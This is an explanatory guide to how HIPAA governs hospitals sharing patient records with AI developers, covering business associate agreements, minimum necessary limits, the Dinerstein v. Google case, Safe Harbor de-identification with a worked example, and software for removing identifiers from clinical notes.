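A limited data set is PHI from which the hospital has removed sixteen kinds of direct identifier, such as names, street addresses, phone numbers and medical record numbers. The hospital must also remove these identifiers for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Unlike Safe Harbor data, a limited data set can include full dates, towns and ZIP codes. Dates are useful for models that predict what will happen to a patient, because the developer can see how quickly a patient deteriorated and whether she fell ill during a flu season.

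The hospital may use or share the set only for research, public health or health care operations. The recipient must sign a data use agreement that sets out what it may do with the data and who may use them. The recipient must protect the data, report any use outside the agreement, bind its subcontractors to the same terms, and promise not to identify or contact the patients.

A research team using a limited data set needs neither authorisations nor a waiver under HIPAA. Hospitals that share few patients can also exchange limited data sets for operations, which they could not do with fully identifiable records. A vendor that wants to build a general product without doing research cannot use a limited data set for that work, because product development is not one of the three permitted purposes.

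Clinical notes are hard to include because doctors write names and phone numbers in the middle of sentences. If the hospital fails to remove them, it has disclosed identifiable PHI, regardless of what the agreement calls the data.

### What a business associate agreement must contain

When an outside company handles the data for the hospital, the agreement adds a second limit to the legal ground. It must set out which uses and disclosures the company may make. Beyond that, the regulation requires the company to:

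- follow the Security Rule and use appropriate safeguards;
- report breaches and any use the agreement does not allow;
- bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions;
- help the hospital when patients ask to see or correct their records, or ask to whom it has disclosed them;
- open its relevant books and records to HHS; and
- return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if feasible.

The hospital must also be able to end the contract if the company commits a material breach. The duty to return or destroy PHI is hard to apply to a trained model, because it depends on whether the model still contains any PHI. Pennic reports that the November amendments give organisations an extended transition period to change qualifying agreements.

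In its 2016 guidance on cloud computing, HHS explained that a provider that holds only encrypted records still needs a business associate agreement, because encryption protects only the records' confidentiality. The provider can still lose them, or leave them open to an attack that makes them unavailable when a doctor needs them. HHS exempts conduits, such as the postal service and internet providers, which carry data and store it only briefly on the way. A company that runs a language model has a weaker argument for going without an agreement than a storage company does, because its model normally has to process the prompt in readable form.

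OCR has enforced the requirement for a business associate agreement against providers that thought their arrangements were harmless. In 2016 Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 to settle a case about the X-ray films of 17,300 patients. Without such an agreement, it had given the films to a company that promised to transfer the images to electronic media in return for the silver in the films. Some AI vendors similarly offer a cheap service in return for what they can extract from the data.

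The November amendments remove providers of telecommunications relay services, which connect deaf and hard-of-hearing callers, from the definition of a business associate. Gayed reports that these providers will no longer need business associate agreements for that work. Some relay services now caption calls with speech recognition software, and the exclusion seems to cover them. It would not cover an AI scribe, even though the scribe also turns speech into text.

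### When a vendor may train on a hospital's records

A vendor may fine-tune a model on a hospital's PHI for that hospital's own use if their agreement allows it, because the vendor is carrying out the hospital's operations on its behalf. If its agreements with several clients allow it, the vendor may also combine their PHI to produce analyses for those clients' operations, which HIPAA calls data aggregation. A typical example is comparing infection rates across ten client hospitals. Building a shared infection model for the same ten hospitals is a reasonable extension, but the argument weakens if the vendor sells the model to an eleventh hospital that contributed no data.

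The contentious case is a vendor training its general product on a hospital's PHI. With a few exceptions, an agreement cannot authorise a vendor to do what the hospital could not do itself. A clause that lets the vendor use PHI "for any purpose, including product improvement" therefore does not make the training lawful on its own.

One exception allows a business associate to use PHI for its own "proper management and administration". Fixing a fault that garbles one client's notes probably qualifies. Vendors can argue that improving a product is also part of running a company, but if the exception covered training a product for sale, it would allow almost any commercial use of patient data and leave very little of the limits on business associates. HHS has not specified exactly which uses qualify. Hospitals should not accept a vendor's broad reading, since they would have to defend the disclosure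 too.

Most vendors avoid the problem by de-identifying the records first. OCR's position is that de-identifying PHI is itself a use of it, so a business associate may do it only if its agreement allows it. HIPAA no longer limits what the vendor does with the data once they are properly de-identified. Many hospitals give this permission in a single sentence of a long contract, and it may be the most valuable thing the vendor gets. A hospital can keep some control by limiting the permission to named products or forbidding the vendor to sell the de-identified data.

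### The terms AI developers offer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered business associate agreements in 2025, but only for some products. OpenAI reviewed requests for agreements covering its API, the interface through which other software sends prompts to its models. These agreements covered only the API functions that could run without OpenAI retaining the data. It also offered agreements to larger organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, but not for its consumer plans or its plan for small teams. In January 2026 it added a version of ChatGPT for hospitals.

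Anthropic made a similar division for its Claude models, offering agreements for its API and a suitably configured Enterprise plan but not for its consumer and Team plans. Google Cloud's customers could accept a standard agreement online, without a case-by-case review. The agreement covered a published list of products, including Vertex AI, the platform through which Google sold access to its Gemini models. Google advised customers not to put PHI into products still in preview.

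OpenAI's terms barred training on business customers' data unless the customer opted in, and Google's terms required the customer's permission or instruction. Anthropic's commercial terms ruled out training on customers' content. A hospital that opted in would still need a legal ground under HIPAA.

All three companies revise their lists of covered products, so a hospital needs to check the terms in force when it signs. The agreement will not cover hospital staff's personal accounts with the same developer.

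### Minimum necessary

Even with a valid ground, for most purposes the hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose needs. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* traces this standard to existing codes of medical confidentiality and requires covered entities to evaluate their own practices.

Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* lists the exceptions, which include disclosures to the patient, uses that the law requires, anything the patient has authorised, and disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment. The treatment exception covers disclosures and requests but not a hospital's internal use of records, so the hospital must still decide which of its staff need which records, though it may decide that doctors need full charts. The exception also does not seem to cover a prompt that the hospital sends to an AI company, even if a doctor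 wrote the prompt to treat a patient, because the company is not a health care provider.

The standard is easy to apply to a single prompt. A doctor who wants help with a letter about a knee operation does not need to paste in the patient's psychiatric history. But software often builds the prompt, and a developer's simplest option is to include the whole chart every time. The regulation allows a hospital to use an entire medical record only when it can specifically justify doing so. Summarizing a patient's full history before a complex operation would qualify, but writing an appointment reminder would not.

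Retrieval can limit what the model receives, because the software copies only the relevant passages into the prompt. The prompt will still contain too much if the search runs with more access than the person asking. HHS's *Minimum Necessary* answers describe the basic rule for internal use as limiting access to staff who need the information for their roles. If a billing clerk can't open therapy records in the ordinary system, the assistant should not be able to search them on her behalf. The hospital has to apply that restriction in the search itself, because telling the model not to reveal the records still leaves them in the prompt.

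Agents are harder to limit because nobody can list in advance every record they will need. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions on its own, such as opening records, ordering tests and sending messages. It is better to treat each agent like an employee with a narrow job than to give it access to every chart, as hospitals are tempted to do. A scheduling agent, for example, gets appointment times, contact details and preparation instructions, and has to ask staff for anything more. The hospital should also log which charts each agent opens, because an agent can read thousands of them before anyone notices.

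Public health agencies already have a milder version of this difficulty. The Network for Public Health Law's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (2025) describes the "headaches" some practitioners have in applying the standard to large, automated, real-time exchanges of records. In those exchanges, people set the categories of data beforehand, whereas an agent chooses what to open as it goes.

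The minimum necessary standard also applies to training, unless the patients have signed authorisations. If developers say that a model learns best from all the data, a hospital can test this by training one version without, say, the social work notes and comparing the results. If performance hardly changes, the hospital will struggle to argue that it needed the notes. For research under a waiver, HHS lets a hospital reasonably rely on documentation from the board that approved the waiver that the request meets the standard.

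The 2021 proposal behind the November amendments included a change to this standard. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* describes it as a new exception for care coordination and case management. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) listed it, for disclosures involving health plans, among the changes that might appear in the final rule. Insurers would gain most, because providers already have the treatment exception when they request records. Under the new exception, an insurer's agent could ask a hospital for a member's full chart to coordinate her care without having to limit the request.

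The exception may not be in the final rule. GAO's review of the rule mentions no change to the minimum necessary standard, so hospitals should check the amended § 164.502(b) before relying on the exception. Either way, the existing limits apply until the amendments take effect.

### Selling PHI

A hospital may not sell PHI unless each patient signs an authorisation stating that the hospital will receive payment. A sale is any disclosure for which the hospital or its business associate directly or indirectly receives something of value from the recipient in return for the PHI. HHS said in 2013 that "something of value" includes benefits other than money, and that licensing access to the data can be a sale even if ownership doesn't change. The rule also covers limited data sets, because they are still PHI.

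The exceptions to HIPAA's restriction on selling PHI cover many ordinary arrangements, including disclosures for treatment and payment. A hospital can pay a vendor to process records on its behalf. It can also disclose PHI for research if it receives no more than a reasonable, cost-based fee for preparing and sending the data. HHS distinguishes payment for data from payment for work, so a company may fund a hospital to carry out a study and receive results that include PHI.

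If an AI company offers a hospital shares, or a large discount on its software, in return for identifiable records to train on, the deal looks like a sale. Calling it a research partnership doesn't change that if the benefit to the hospital exceeds the cost of supplying the data. The ban on sales doesn't cover properly de-identified records, which is one reason commercial deals use them.

### Dinerstein v. Google

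The best-known American lawsuit over patient records and AI development raised the question of whether the records had been sold. It arose from a research partnership that the University of Chicago and Google announced in 2017 to predict medical events from health records. The university's medical centre gave Google several years of adult patients' records. These omitted names but included dates of service and free-text notes, from which the centre said it had removed identifying details. The data use agreement barred Google from trying to identify anyone. In return for the records, the university received a perpetual licence to use the resulting models for its own non-commercial research. The researchers reported in 2018 that their models could predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days.

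Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed at the hospital twice in June 2015, sued the university, the medical centre and Google in 2019 on behalf of a proposed class of patients. HIPAA gave him no right to sue, so he brought claims under Illinois law, including breach of contract, consumer fraud, unjust enrichment and invasion of privacy. He said the hospital had promised confidentiality in its forms and privacy notice and had sold his records without permission. He also argued that Google could identify the patients by combining the dates with the location data it collects from phones.

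Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer dismissed the case in 2020. She thought it plausible that the university's licence counted as payment for the records, but found, among other things, that Dinerstein had not shown the economic loss that his contract claim required.

On 11 July 2023 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held that Dinerstein lacked standing, which requires a person suing in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury. He did not allege that Google had identified him or taken any step to do so, and Google would have had to break its agreement to try. The court found the risk of future identification too speculative. It also held that a breach of contract does not establish standing by itself, and it rejected his argument that he had overpaid for his care.

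The appeals court therefore never decided whether the transfer complied with HIPAA or whether the licence made it a sale. The records did not meet Safe Harbor because they still contained dates. They might have qualified as a limited data set if the notes contained no direct identifiers, but the transfer could still have been a sale. The ruling does not approve similar deals by other hospitals. OCR does not need to show that a patient was injured, and some state courts have looser standing rules. A patient who could show that a model had reproduced her record under her name would have a much stronger claim to an injury than Dinerstein did.

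### Which ground fits which use

| AI use | Likely ground | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe drafts the note of a visit | Treatment | Business associate agreement with the vendor |
| Assistant answers a doctor's question from the chart | Treatment | Search limited to what that doctor may see |
| Model suggests billing codes or drafts an appeal | Payment | Minimum necessary |
| Hospital trains a model for its own wards | Operations | General knowledge is not the primary purpose |
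| Vendor fine-tunes a model for one hospital | Operations | Agreement allows it; the vendor does not reuse the PHI |
| Vendor combines clients' records to analyse their care | Operations (data aggregation) | Each client's agreement allows it |
| Hospitals with few shared patients pool records to improve care | Operations, with a limited data set | Data use agreement |
| Study of whether a model works across many hospitals | Research | Authorisation, waiver or limited data set |
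| Vendor trains a general product on identifiable records | Usually none without patients' authorisation | Otherwise de-identify first, if the agreement allows it |
| Hospital receives shares or discounts for identifiable records | Patients' authorisation | The form must state that the hospital receives payment |
| Doctor pastes notes into a personal chatbot account | None | Use a product covered by the hospital's agreement |

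## Removing the eighteen identifiers under Safe Harbor

A vendor that wants to train a general product on patient records usually needs them de-identified first, and Safe Harbor is the simpler of HIPAA's two methods. The hospital must remove eighteen types of identifier and have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

The Safe Harbor method is in § 164.514 of the Privacy Rule, which HHS last amended in 2013, according to *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The November 2026 amendments do not seem to change the method. The proposal behind them (HHS, 2021) addressed the same section to simplify identity checks on patients who ask for their records.

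### The eighteen identifiers

A hospital must remove:

1. names;
2. places smaller than a state, including street addresses, towns, counties and ZIP codes, although the first three digits of a ZIP code can usually stay;
3. every part of a date except the year, if the date relates directly to the person, and all ages over 89;
4. phone numbers;
5. fax numbers;
6. email addresses;
7. Social Security numbers;
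8. medical record numbers;
9. health insurance membership numbers;
10. account numbers;
11. certificate and licence numbers;
12. licence plates and other vehicle identifiers;
13. serial numbers and other identifiers of devices, such as pacemakers;
14. web addresses;
15. IP addresses;
16. biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints;
17. full-face photographs and comparable images; and
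18. "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code".

The list also applies to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. A hospital therefore has to remove the daughter's mobile number from the emergency contact field, the husband's insurance number from the billing record and the name of the factory where the patient works. If the family history gives 3 March 2011 as the date the patient's mother died, only the year can stay.

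According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, Safe Harbor doesn't require a hospital to remove the names of doctors and nurses unless it knows that a name would help identify the patient. If the patient works at the hospital, though, the hospital is also her employer, and Safe Harbor requires removing employers' identifiers.

### ZIP codes and the 20,000-person rule

A hospital can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area formed by all the ZIP codes that begin with those digits. Otherwise it must change them to 000. The exception covers only the first three digits, although some public health researchers have read the rule as allowing a full five-digit code if enough people live in that ZIP code.

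The regulation doesn't name the small areas. It refers hospitals to the Census Bureau's current public data. OCR's 2012 guidance lists 17 prefixes that were too small in the 2000 Census and warns hospitals not to rely on the list once newer data exist. Cook (2016), in *Sparsely populated zip codes*, gives a shorter list of 14 from the 2010 Census. The two lists compare as follows:

| Census in which the area had 20,000 people or fewer | First three digits |
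|---|---|
| Both 2000 and 2010 | 036, 059, 102, 203, 556, 692, 821, 823, 878, 879, 884, 893 |
| 2000 only | 063, 790, 830, 831, 890 |
| 2010 only | 205, 369 |

A hospital that still uses OCR's list would wrongly release the three-digit ZIP codes 205, in Washington, D.C., and 369, in Alabama. The 2010 list is also out of date, because the Census Bureau has since published the 2020 Census results. Cook found no apparent changes in survey data from 2017, but advised using the official census.

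Hospitals can work out which three-digit ZIP prefixes currently have 20,000 or fewer people. The Postal Service designed ZIP codes for delivering mail, so the Census Bureau counts people in approximate areas called ZIP Code Tabulation Areas. The hospital adds up the 2020 population of the areas that share each prefix and marks every total of 20,000 or less. The Census Bureau's *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)* explains that some valid ZIP codes have no such area. If a prefix has no population figure, the hospital should change it to 000.

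Software can also mishandle leading zeros. If a spreadsheet stores the New Hampshire ZIP code 03608 as a number, it becomes 3608, and a program that keeps the first three digits will return 360. The program then releases that prefix because it belongs to an area of Alabama with far more than 20,000 people.

Other location data can narrow down where a patient lives even when the three-digit ZIP prefix covers enough people to be released. Cook (2019), in *Three-digit zip codes and data privacy*, gives the example of 834, which covers about 200,000 people, nearly all in Idaho. About 500 live in Wyoming, all in ZIP code 83414. Safe Harbor lets a hospital release the state, but a record that gives both "834" and "Wyoming" limits the patient to those 500 people.

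*Beyond Safe Harbor* (2021) describes a similar problem with rural-urban commuting area codes, which classify places by population density, urbanisation and commuting. Health researchers use them to compare rural and urban patients. In Massachusetts, combining these codes with the permitted prefix 013 revealed two full ZIP codes.

### Dates and ages

Safe Harbor allows only the year of any date that relates directly to a patient, including dates of birth, admission, discharge and death. OCR applies the same rule to the dates of laboratory tests. A hospital can write "2025" but not "November 2025", and it can't write "Thanksgiving 2025" because that names a day.

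Exact ages up to 89 can stay. The hospital must put anyone older into a single category, 90 or older, because so few people share each age above 89 that a neighbour or relative could easily recognise one.

A year can also reveal an age over 89. In OCR's example, a patient born in 1910 received care in 2010, so she was about 100. The hospital must change the year of birth to "on or before 1920". The same goes for less obvious clues. If a chart from 2026 lists a high school graduation in 1950, the patient is probably about 94, so the hospital should remove the graduation year.

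### Partial and hashed identifiers

According to OCR, a data set that includes patients' initials or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers does not meet Safe Harbor. Hospitals often want to keep such partial identifiers so that they can match a patient's records across files.

Even the last four digits of a Social Security number can identify a patient when combined with other data. Those digits have about 10,000 possible values, so in a three-digit ZIP area of 500,000 people, about 50 share any given ending. If the patient is a woman, about 25 people remain, and her year of birth will usually be enough to identify her.

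Another common idea is to replace the number with a hash. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same string. Nobody has a practical way to reverse a good hash function, so the result looks anonymous.

An attacker can recover a Social Security number from its hash without reversing the hash function. The numbers have nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them, and a single modern graphics card can calculate a billion hashes in about a second. The attacker hashes every possible number, stores the results and looks up the hash from the data set. The same attack works on phone numbers and most medical record numbers.

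Mixing a secret key into each number before hashing it stops the attack, because an outsider without the key cannot calculate the same hashes. Under Safe Harbor, OCR tells hospitals that they generally have to remove any code derived from PHI. Its guidance leaves some doubt about keyed hashes, because it counts a hash without a secret key as an identifying code, which might suggest that a hash with one is acceptable. OCR accepts keyed hashes under Expert Determination if the hospital keeps the key secret.

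A hospital would have a weak argument that keyed hashes meet Safe Harbor. Guidance from the HHS Office for Civil Rights carries a notice that it lacks the force of law, but the regulation itself forbids a hospital to derive re-identification codes from information about the patient. A hospital can avoid this legal risk by using random numbers as the codes.

### Any other unique number, characteristic or code

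The last item on the list covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code. OCR's examples include clinical trial participants' record numbers and the barcodes that hospital systems attach to patients' records and medicines.

An identifying characteristic is harder to recognise than a number because no database column has that label. OCR's example is the occupation "current President of State University", though "teacher" would be fine. Medical details can also identify someone, such as a note that the patient was the first person in the state to receive a hand transplant. Software that searches only for patterns of digits will miss both the job title and the note.

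### One record from start to finish

Edith Marlow is an invented patient. Her hospital wants to include her record in a data set for a company building a model to predict how long pneumonia patients will stay in the hospital.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Edith Marlow | Removed |
| Social Security number | 000-45-6789 | Removed |
| Medical record number | 4471902 | Removed |
| Date of birth | 8 May 1933 | On or before 1936 |
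| Age | 93 | 90 or older |
| Sex | Female | Female |
| State | New Hampshire | Removed |
| ZIP code | 03608 | 000 |
| Admitted | 14 September 2026 | 2026 |
| Discharged | 19 September 2026 | 2026 |
| Length of stay | 5 days | 5 days |
| Occupation | Former director of the state opera | Retired |
| Emergency contact | Paul Marlow (son), 603-555-0142 | Removed |
| Doctor | Dr Lin Shah | Removed |
| Diagnosis | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
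| Record code | None | 58213, chosen at random |

The Social Security number in the patient's record is invalid, because the government does not issue numbers beginning with 000. The hospital still removes it, because a clerk may have made the same mistake in another file, and the wrong number would then link the two records just as the correct one would.

The ZIP code prefix 036 had 20,000 or fewer people in both 2000 and 2010, so the hospital changes it to 000 unless its 2020 population was above that limit. Safe Harbor would let the hospital keep "New Hampshire", but 036 is the only New Hampshire prefix on the 2010 list, so anyone who looked up the list could turn "New Hampshire, 000" back into 036. Perhaps a hundred women over 89 live in an area of that size, and only a few of them would have gone into hospital with pneumonia in 2026. The hospital therefore drops the state from every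 record in the data set. If the company needs states more than ZIP codes, the hospital could drop the ZIP codes instead.

The hospital can legally leave the doctor's name in, but anyone could look up where Dr Shah works and learn roughly where the patient lives. The model doesn't need the name, so the hospital removes it.

The occupation must be removed because few people have directed a state opera. "Retired" is enough for the company, which might need to know that she doesn't have a job to return to.

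### Actual knowledge

OCR defines actual knowledge, the second condition, as "clear and direct knowledge" that the remaining information could identify a patient. It gives four examples of hospitals that would have it:

- A record lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Adding almost any other detail, such as her age or state, would identify her.
- The researcher who will receive the data works for the hospital and has a relative among the patients. The hospital knows that the researcher could recognise the relative from an unusual series of operations.
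- A patient gave birth to an unusually large number of babies at once, and the hospital knows that the press reported it.
- Someone has told the hospital that the recipient has a table or algorithm for identifying the patients. The hospital can go ahead only if it later receives information confirming that the recipient has no such means.

In the first three examples, OCR reasons that the risk is so plain the hospital "must have concluded" that someone could identify the patient. A hospital therefore can't defend itself by claiming that nobody on its staff drew that conclusion. But the standard is still much lower than a duty to investigate.

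According to OCR, a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because it has read studies in which researchers re-identified health data. Knowing that a method exists does not mean knowing that a particular recipient will use it on the hospital's records. OCR also does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has a skilled researcher's abilities, because that would defeat Safe Harbor's purpose of giving them a simple way to de-identify data.

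The same reasoning seems to cover language models. A hospital does not have actual knowledge just because it has read that models can identify people from anonymous text and the company receiving its data uses such models. It would have actual knowledge if its own staff gave the records to a model and the model correctly named a patient, or if a company with phone location data, like Google in the Dinerstein case, told the hospital it could match the records to people.

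Safe Harbor gives hospitals an unfortunate incentive not to test whether their data can identify patients. A hospital that never tests can usually release the data as they are, while one that tests and identifies someone has to fix the problem before it can rely on the method. OCR allows but does not require hospitals to ask recipients to promise not to identify anyone. The promise is useful, but the hospital must still remove the eighteen identifiers and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

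### Codes for re-identifying a hospital's own records

Hospitals sometimes need to trace a de-identified record back to the patient. A company analysing old chest scans might find what looks like an untreated tumour, or the hospital might want to add next year's test results to the record. The Privacy Rule therefore lets a hospital put a code on each record and keep a table that links the codes to its patients.

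The re-identification code must not be derived from or related to information about the patient, and nobody may be able to translate it into the patient's identity by other means. The hospital may not use or disclose the code for any purpose other than re-identification, and it may not disclose the means of re-identification. Edith Marlow's code, 58213, meets the first requirement because the hospital chose it at random. Numbering patients in order of admission would be a mistake because the numbers would show roughly when each patient came in.

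The company receives the codes but not the table. If it finds the tumour, it reports the code, and the hospital looks up the patient and contacts her. Once the hospital has linked the record to her, its copy is PHI again.

This arrangement works less well when a vendor de-identifies a hospital's records for its own use. If the vendor keeps the table linking records to patients, it can identify everyone in the data, so it can hardly claim to hold de-identified data. Their agreement should require the vendor to return the table or never make one.

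### What Safe Harbor gives and what it costs

Safe Harbor's main advantage is certainty. A hospital that meets both conditions can release the data without hiring a statistician or relying on anyone's estimate of the risk. The method also takes little work for billing tables and other records with labelled columns, because a programmer can write the rules once and run them on a million patients. OCR acknowledges that some risk of identification remains even when a hospital follows the method properly.

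Removing the identifiers also removes useful information, and for many models the most serious loss is dates. If every event in a chart is dated only "2026", a model can't learn that a patient's kidneys began to fail two days after she started a new drug, or even which event came first.

Keeping the intervals between events restores much of the information lost when dates are removed. The chart can show the drug on day 1 and the first abnormal result on day 3 without giving a date. The regulation doesn't mention intervals, and OCR rejects derivatives of the listed identifiers, so one objection is that an interval is derived from two dates. But an age is derived from a date of birth, and the regulation allows ages up to 89. It is therefore reasonable, though not certain, to read the regulation as allowing intervals.

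Some hospitals shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days instead of removing them. This preserves the intervals between dates, but the records still contain complete dates, and the regulation has no exception for altered ones, so an expert should approve this approach. Neither intervals nor shifted dates would show a model whether a patient's stay came before the hospital adopted a new drug.

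Other losses depend on what the developer is building. A dementia model learns less about the very old if everyone aged 90 or older is in one group. Device makers can't connect a failed implant to its production batch without the serial number. An AI scribe company that wants to train on recordings has to deal with the patient's voice, since software can compute a voice print from it. A photograph of a rash on the face is often a full-face photograph. Some head scans may also count as "comparable images", because software can reconstruct a recognisable face from them.

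A developer that needs real dates can ask for a limited data set if its work is research, or have an expert assess a data set that keeps the dates. Safe Harbor also takes much more work for clinical notes, because the hospital has to find the identifiers before it can remove them.

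## Removing identifiers from clinical notes with software

HHS holds clinical notes to the same standard as tables, even though notes have no columns to delete. Under its guidance, a hospital must remove a listed identifier wherever it appears in the record "if it is recognizable as an identifier". For example, the hospital must remove a mention that the patient is executive vice president of the state university. It can keep the words "Newark, NJ" in an intake note that doesn't explain them, because nobody can tell whether the patient lives there, crashed a car there or used to see a doctor there.

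Removing identifiers from notes matters most for language models, because they learn from text. A developer who wants to predict sepsis can do a lot with columns of test results, but an AI scribe or a tool that drafts discharge summaries has to learn from real notes. Hospitals have too many notes for people to remove the identifiers by hand. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) cites a measurement of about 87 seconds per note, and at that rate a million notes would take one person about twelve working years.

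### How software finds identifiers

Suppose a nurse writes about Edith Marlow: "Son Paul drove Mrs Marlow in from Walpole. Coughing since Labor Day. Parkinson's stable. Paul on 603-555-0142." The software should remove Paul, Marlow, Walpole, Labor Day and the phone number, and leave Parkinson's.

The oldest method uses rules and dictionaries. A rule finds anything formatted like a phone number, and a dictionary of surnames and towns finds Marlow and Walpole. The method is fast, and staff can see why the program removed a word. But if the dictionary lists Parkinson as a surname, the program will also delete the name of the disease unless someone writes a rule to protect it. Rules without dictionaries catch only identifiers with a predictable format. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026), pattern rules alone found 26% of the identifiers in nursing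 notes from intensive care.

A trained tagger is a small language model that labels every word as ordinary text or as part of an identifier. It learns from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. Because it uses the surrounding words, it can tell the disease in "Parkinson's stable" from the surname in "Mr Parkinson is stable". Taggers are less reliable on notes unlike the ones they learned from. Burkin cites one that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary programs found 97%.

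A large language model can remove identifiers using a prompt that describes them, without any notes in which they are already marked. The simplest method is to have the model return the whole note with labels in place of the identifiers, but it may reword a sentence or stop before the end. Burkin's program has the model return only a list of identifiers, then searches the note for each one and ignores any that aren't there. Developers can also fine-tune a smaller model to do the task well.

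Large models are slow. The two largest that Zambare and colleagues tested, with 70 billion weights or more, processed 8 to 10 words a second, while a tagger built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, processed about 2,000. At those speeds, a million notes of 500 words each would take the large models more than a year and a half and the tagger about three days. If the model runs on another company's servers, the hospital needs a business associate agreement, because the notes it sends still contain the identifiers.

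In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the identifiers in about 13,000 Stanford notes, then used those labels to train a small tagger that runs on a hospital's own computers. They estimated that running Gemini on Stanford's whole archive would cost about $694,000. The small tagger found 81% of identifiers, averaged over nine types, compared with Gemini's 90%.

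Layered systems run several of these methods and remove everything that any of them flags. This works because the methods make different mistakes. In Burkin's development tests, a language model found 95.6% of identifiers and a trained tagger found 87.0%, but together they found 98.7%, mainly because the tagger found place names that the language model had missed. The combined system also makes every wrong removal that any of its methods makes. Burkin's system returns nothing if any detector fails, so that nobody mistakes a partly cleaned note for a clean one.

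### Replacing identifiers with realistic fakes

Software can black out an identifier it finds, replace it with a label such as NAME, or replace it with an invented value of the same type, called a surrogate. Surrogates hide identifiers that the software missed, an effect David Carrell and colleagues called "hiding in plain sight" in 2013. A missed "Marlow" is obviously real in a note full of labels, but a reader who sees it beside invented names like Carter and Quinn can't tell which one belongs to a patient. If the software catches 99% of names and replaces them with surrogates, only about one in a hundred names in the released notes is real.

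Someone looking for Edith Marlow can still search for her name, and a real phone number still works. An attacker could also run the same software on the released notes. It would flag most of the ordinary names it had inserted but miss the same unusual ones it missed the first time, so the names it didn't flag would be more likely to be real.

The surrogates that replace identifiers also have to be consistent. Das, Mandal and colleagues at Oracle Health (2026) give an example in *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach*. One doctor, written as "Jon Smith" and "J Smith", becomes "Morgan Blake" and "B Cooper". The patient's new date of birth makes him 43, but the note still mentions his 50th birthday. A model trained on such notes learns false connections between age and disease. The Oracle Health system keeps a graph of the people, places and events in each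 patient's records. It gave 92.5% of mentions a consistent surrogate, against 62.1% for a system that relied on prompts.

Posada and colleagues shifted all the dates in a patient's notes by the same number of days, between 3 and 90. A hospital should get an expert's approval before doing this, as it should for shifted dates in tables.

### What 99% recall leaves behind

Recall is the share of the real identifiers that the software removes. When recall is low, the notes still contain information that could identify patients. Precision is the share of the removed items that were identifiers. When precision is low, the software is also deleting medical information. If a note contains ten identifiers and the software removes twelve items, nine of them identifiers, its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%.

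Software with 99% recall would leave 100,000 identifiers in one million notes that contain ten identifiers each. Ten per note is a modest assumption, since Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) found an average of 53 per note in the 100 children's cancer notes they studied in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*.

If the misses are random, the software has a 0.99^10 chance, or about 90%, of catching every identifier in a note that contains ten. Roughly 96,000 of the million notes would then still contain an identifier. If the notes belong to 50,000 patients with twenty notes each, each patient has 200 identifiers, and the chance that the software catches all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Some 43,000 patients would have at least one identifier left. Researchers usually need to know which notes belong to the same patient,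 so a data set links them by a code, and one missed name can then identify the patient in all twenty notes.

Software that doesn't recognise an unusual surname tends to miss it in note after note. As a result, fewer patients have identifiers left in their notes than if misses were random, but those patients' names may appear dozens of times.

Recall per note or per patient is therefore more useful to a hospital than recall per word, which also depends heavily on identifiers that are easy to find. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in the children's cancer notes, so software that removed every date and only 90% of the other identifiers would reach 97% recall. Accuracy, the share of all words the software handles correctly, is even less useful, because most words in a note identify nobody. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Presidio,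 Microsoft's open-source tool, that reached 98% accuracy on a set of discharge summaries but missed a quarter of the identifying words.

Das and colleagues use a stricter measure called all-or-nothing recall. For each type of identifier, a document counts as a success only if the software removes every instance. On Oracle's own test documents, their system scored 92% overall and 97% for people's names, just short of the target of more than 97.5%. Measuring all-or-nothing recall per patient would be stricter than measuring it per document.

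### How well current systems do

In November 2026 Burkin compared his layered system with five existing tools on notes from MIMIC, a research collection from a Boston hospital. He specified the comparison in advance. The existing tools included a tagger from Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania, a privacy filter from OpenAI, and two programs that use rules and dictionaries, deid and Philter. His system ran on a single graphics card, so the notes never had to leave the building.

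| System | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, tuned for recall | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| Layered, tuned for precision | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| deid, with lists made for these nursing notes | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn tagger | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
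| Philter | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |

The version tuned for recall missed 10 of the 889 identifiers in the nursing notes. Nearly half of its removals there were mistakes, though they deleted only 0.57% of the other text. Burkin counted an identifier as found if the software removed any part of it, which is generous, since removing "Edith" and leaving "Marlow" would count. Philter removed at least part of 99.4% of the identifiers in the discharge summaries but only 83% of their characters.

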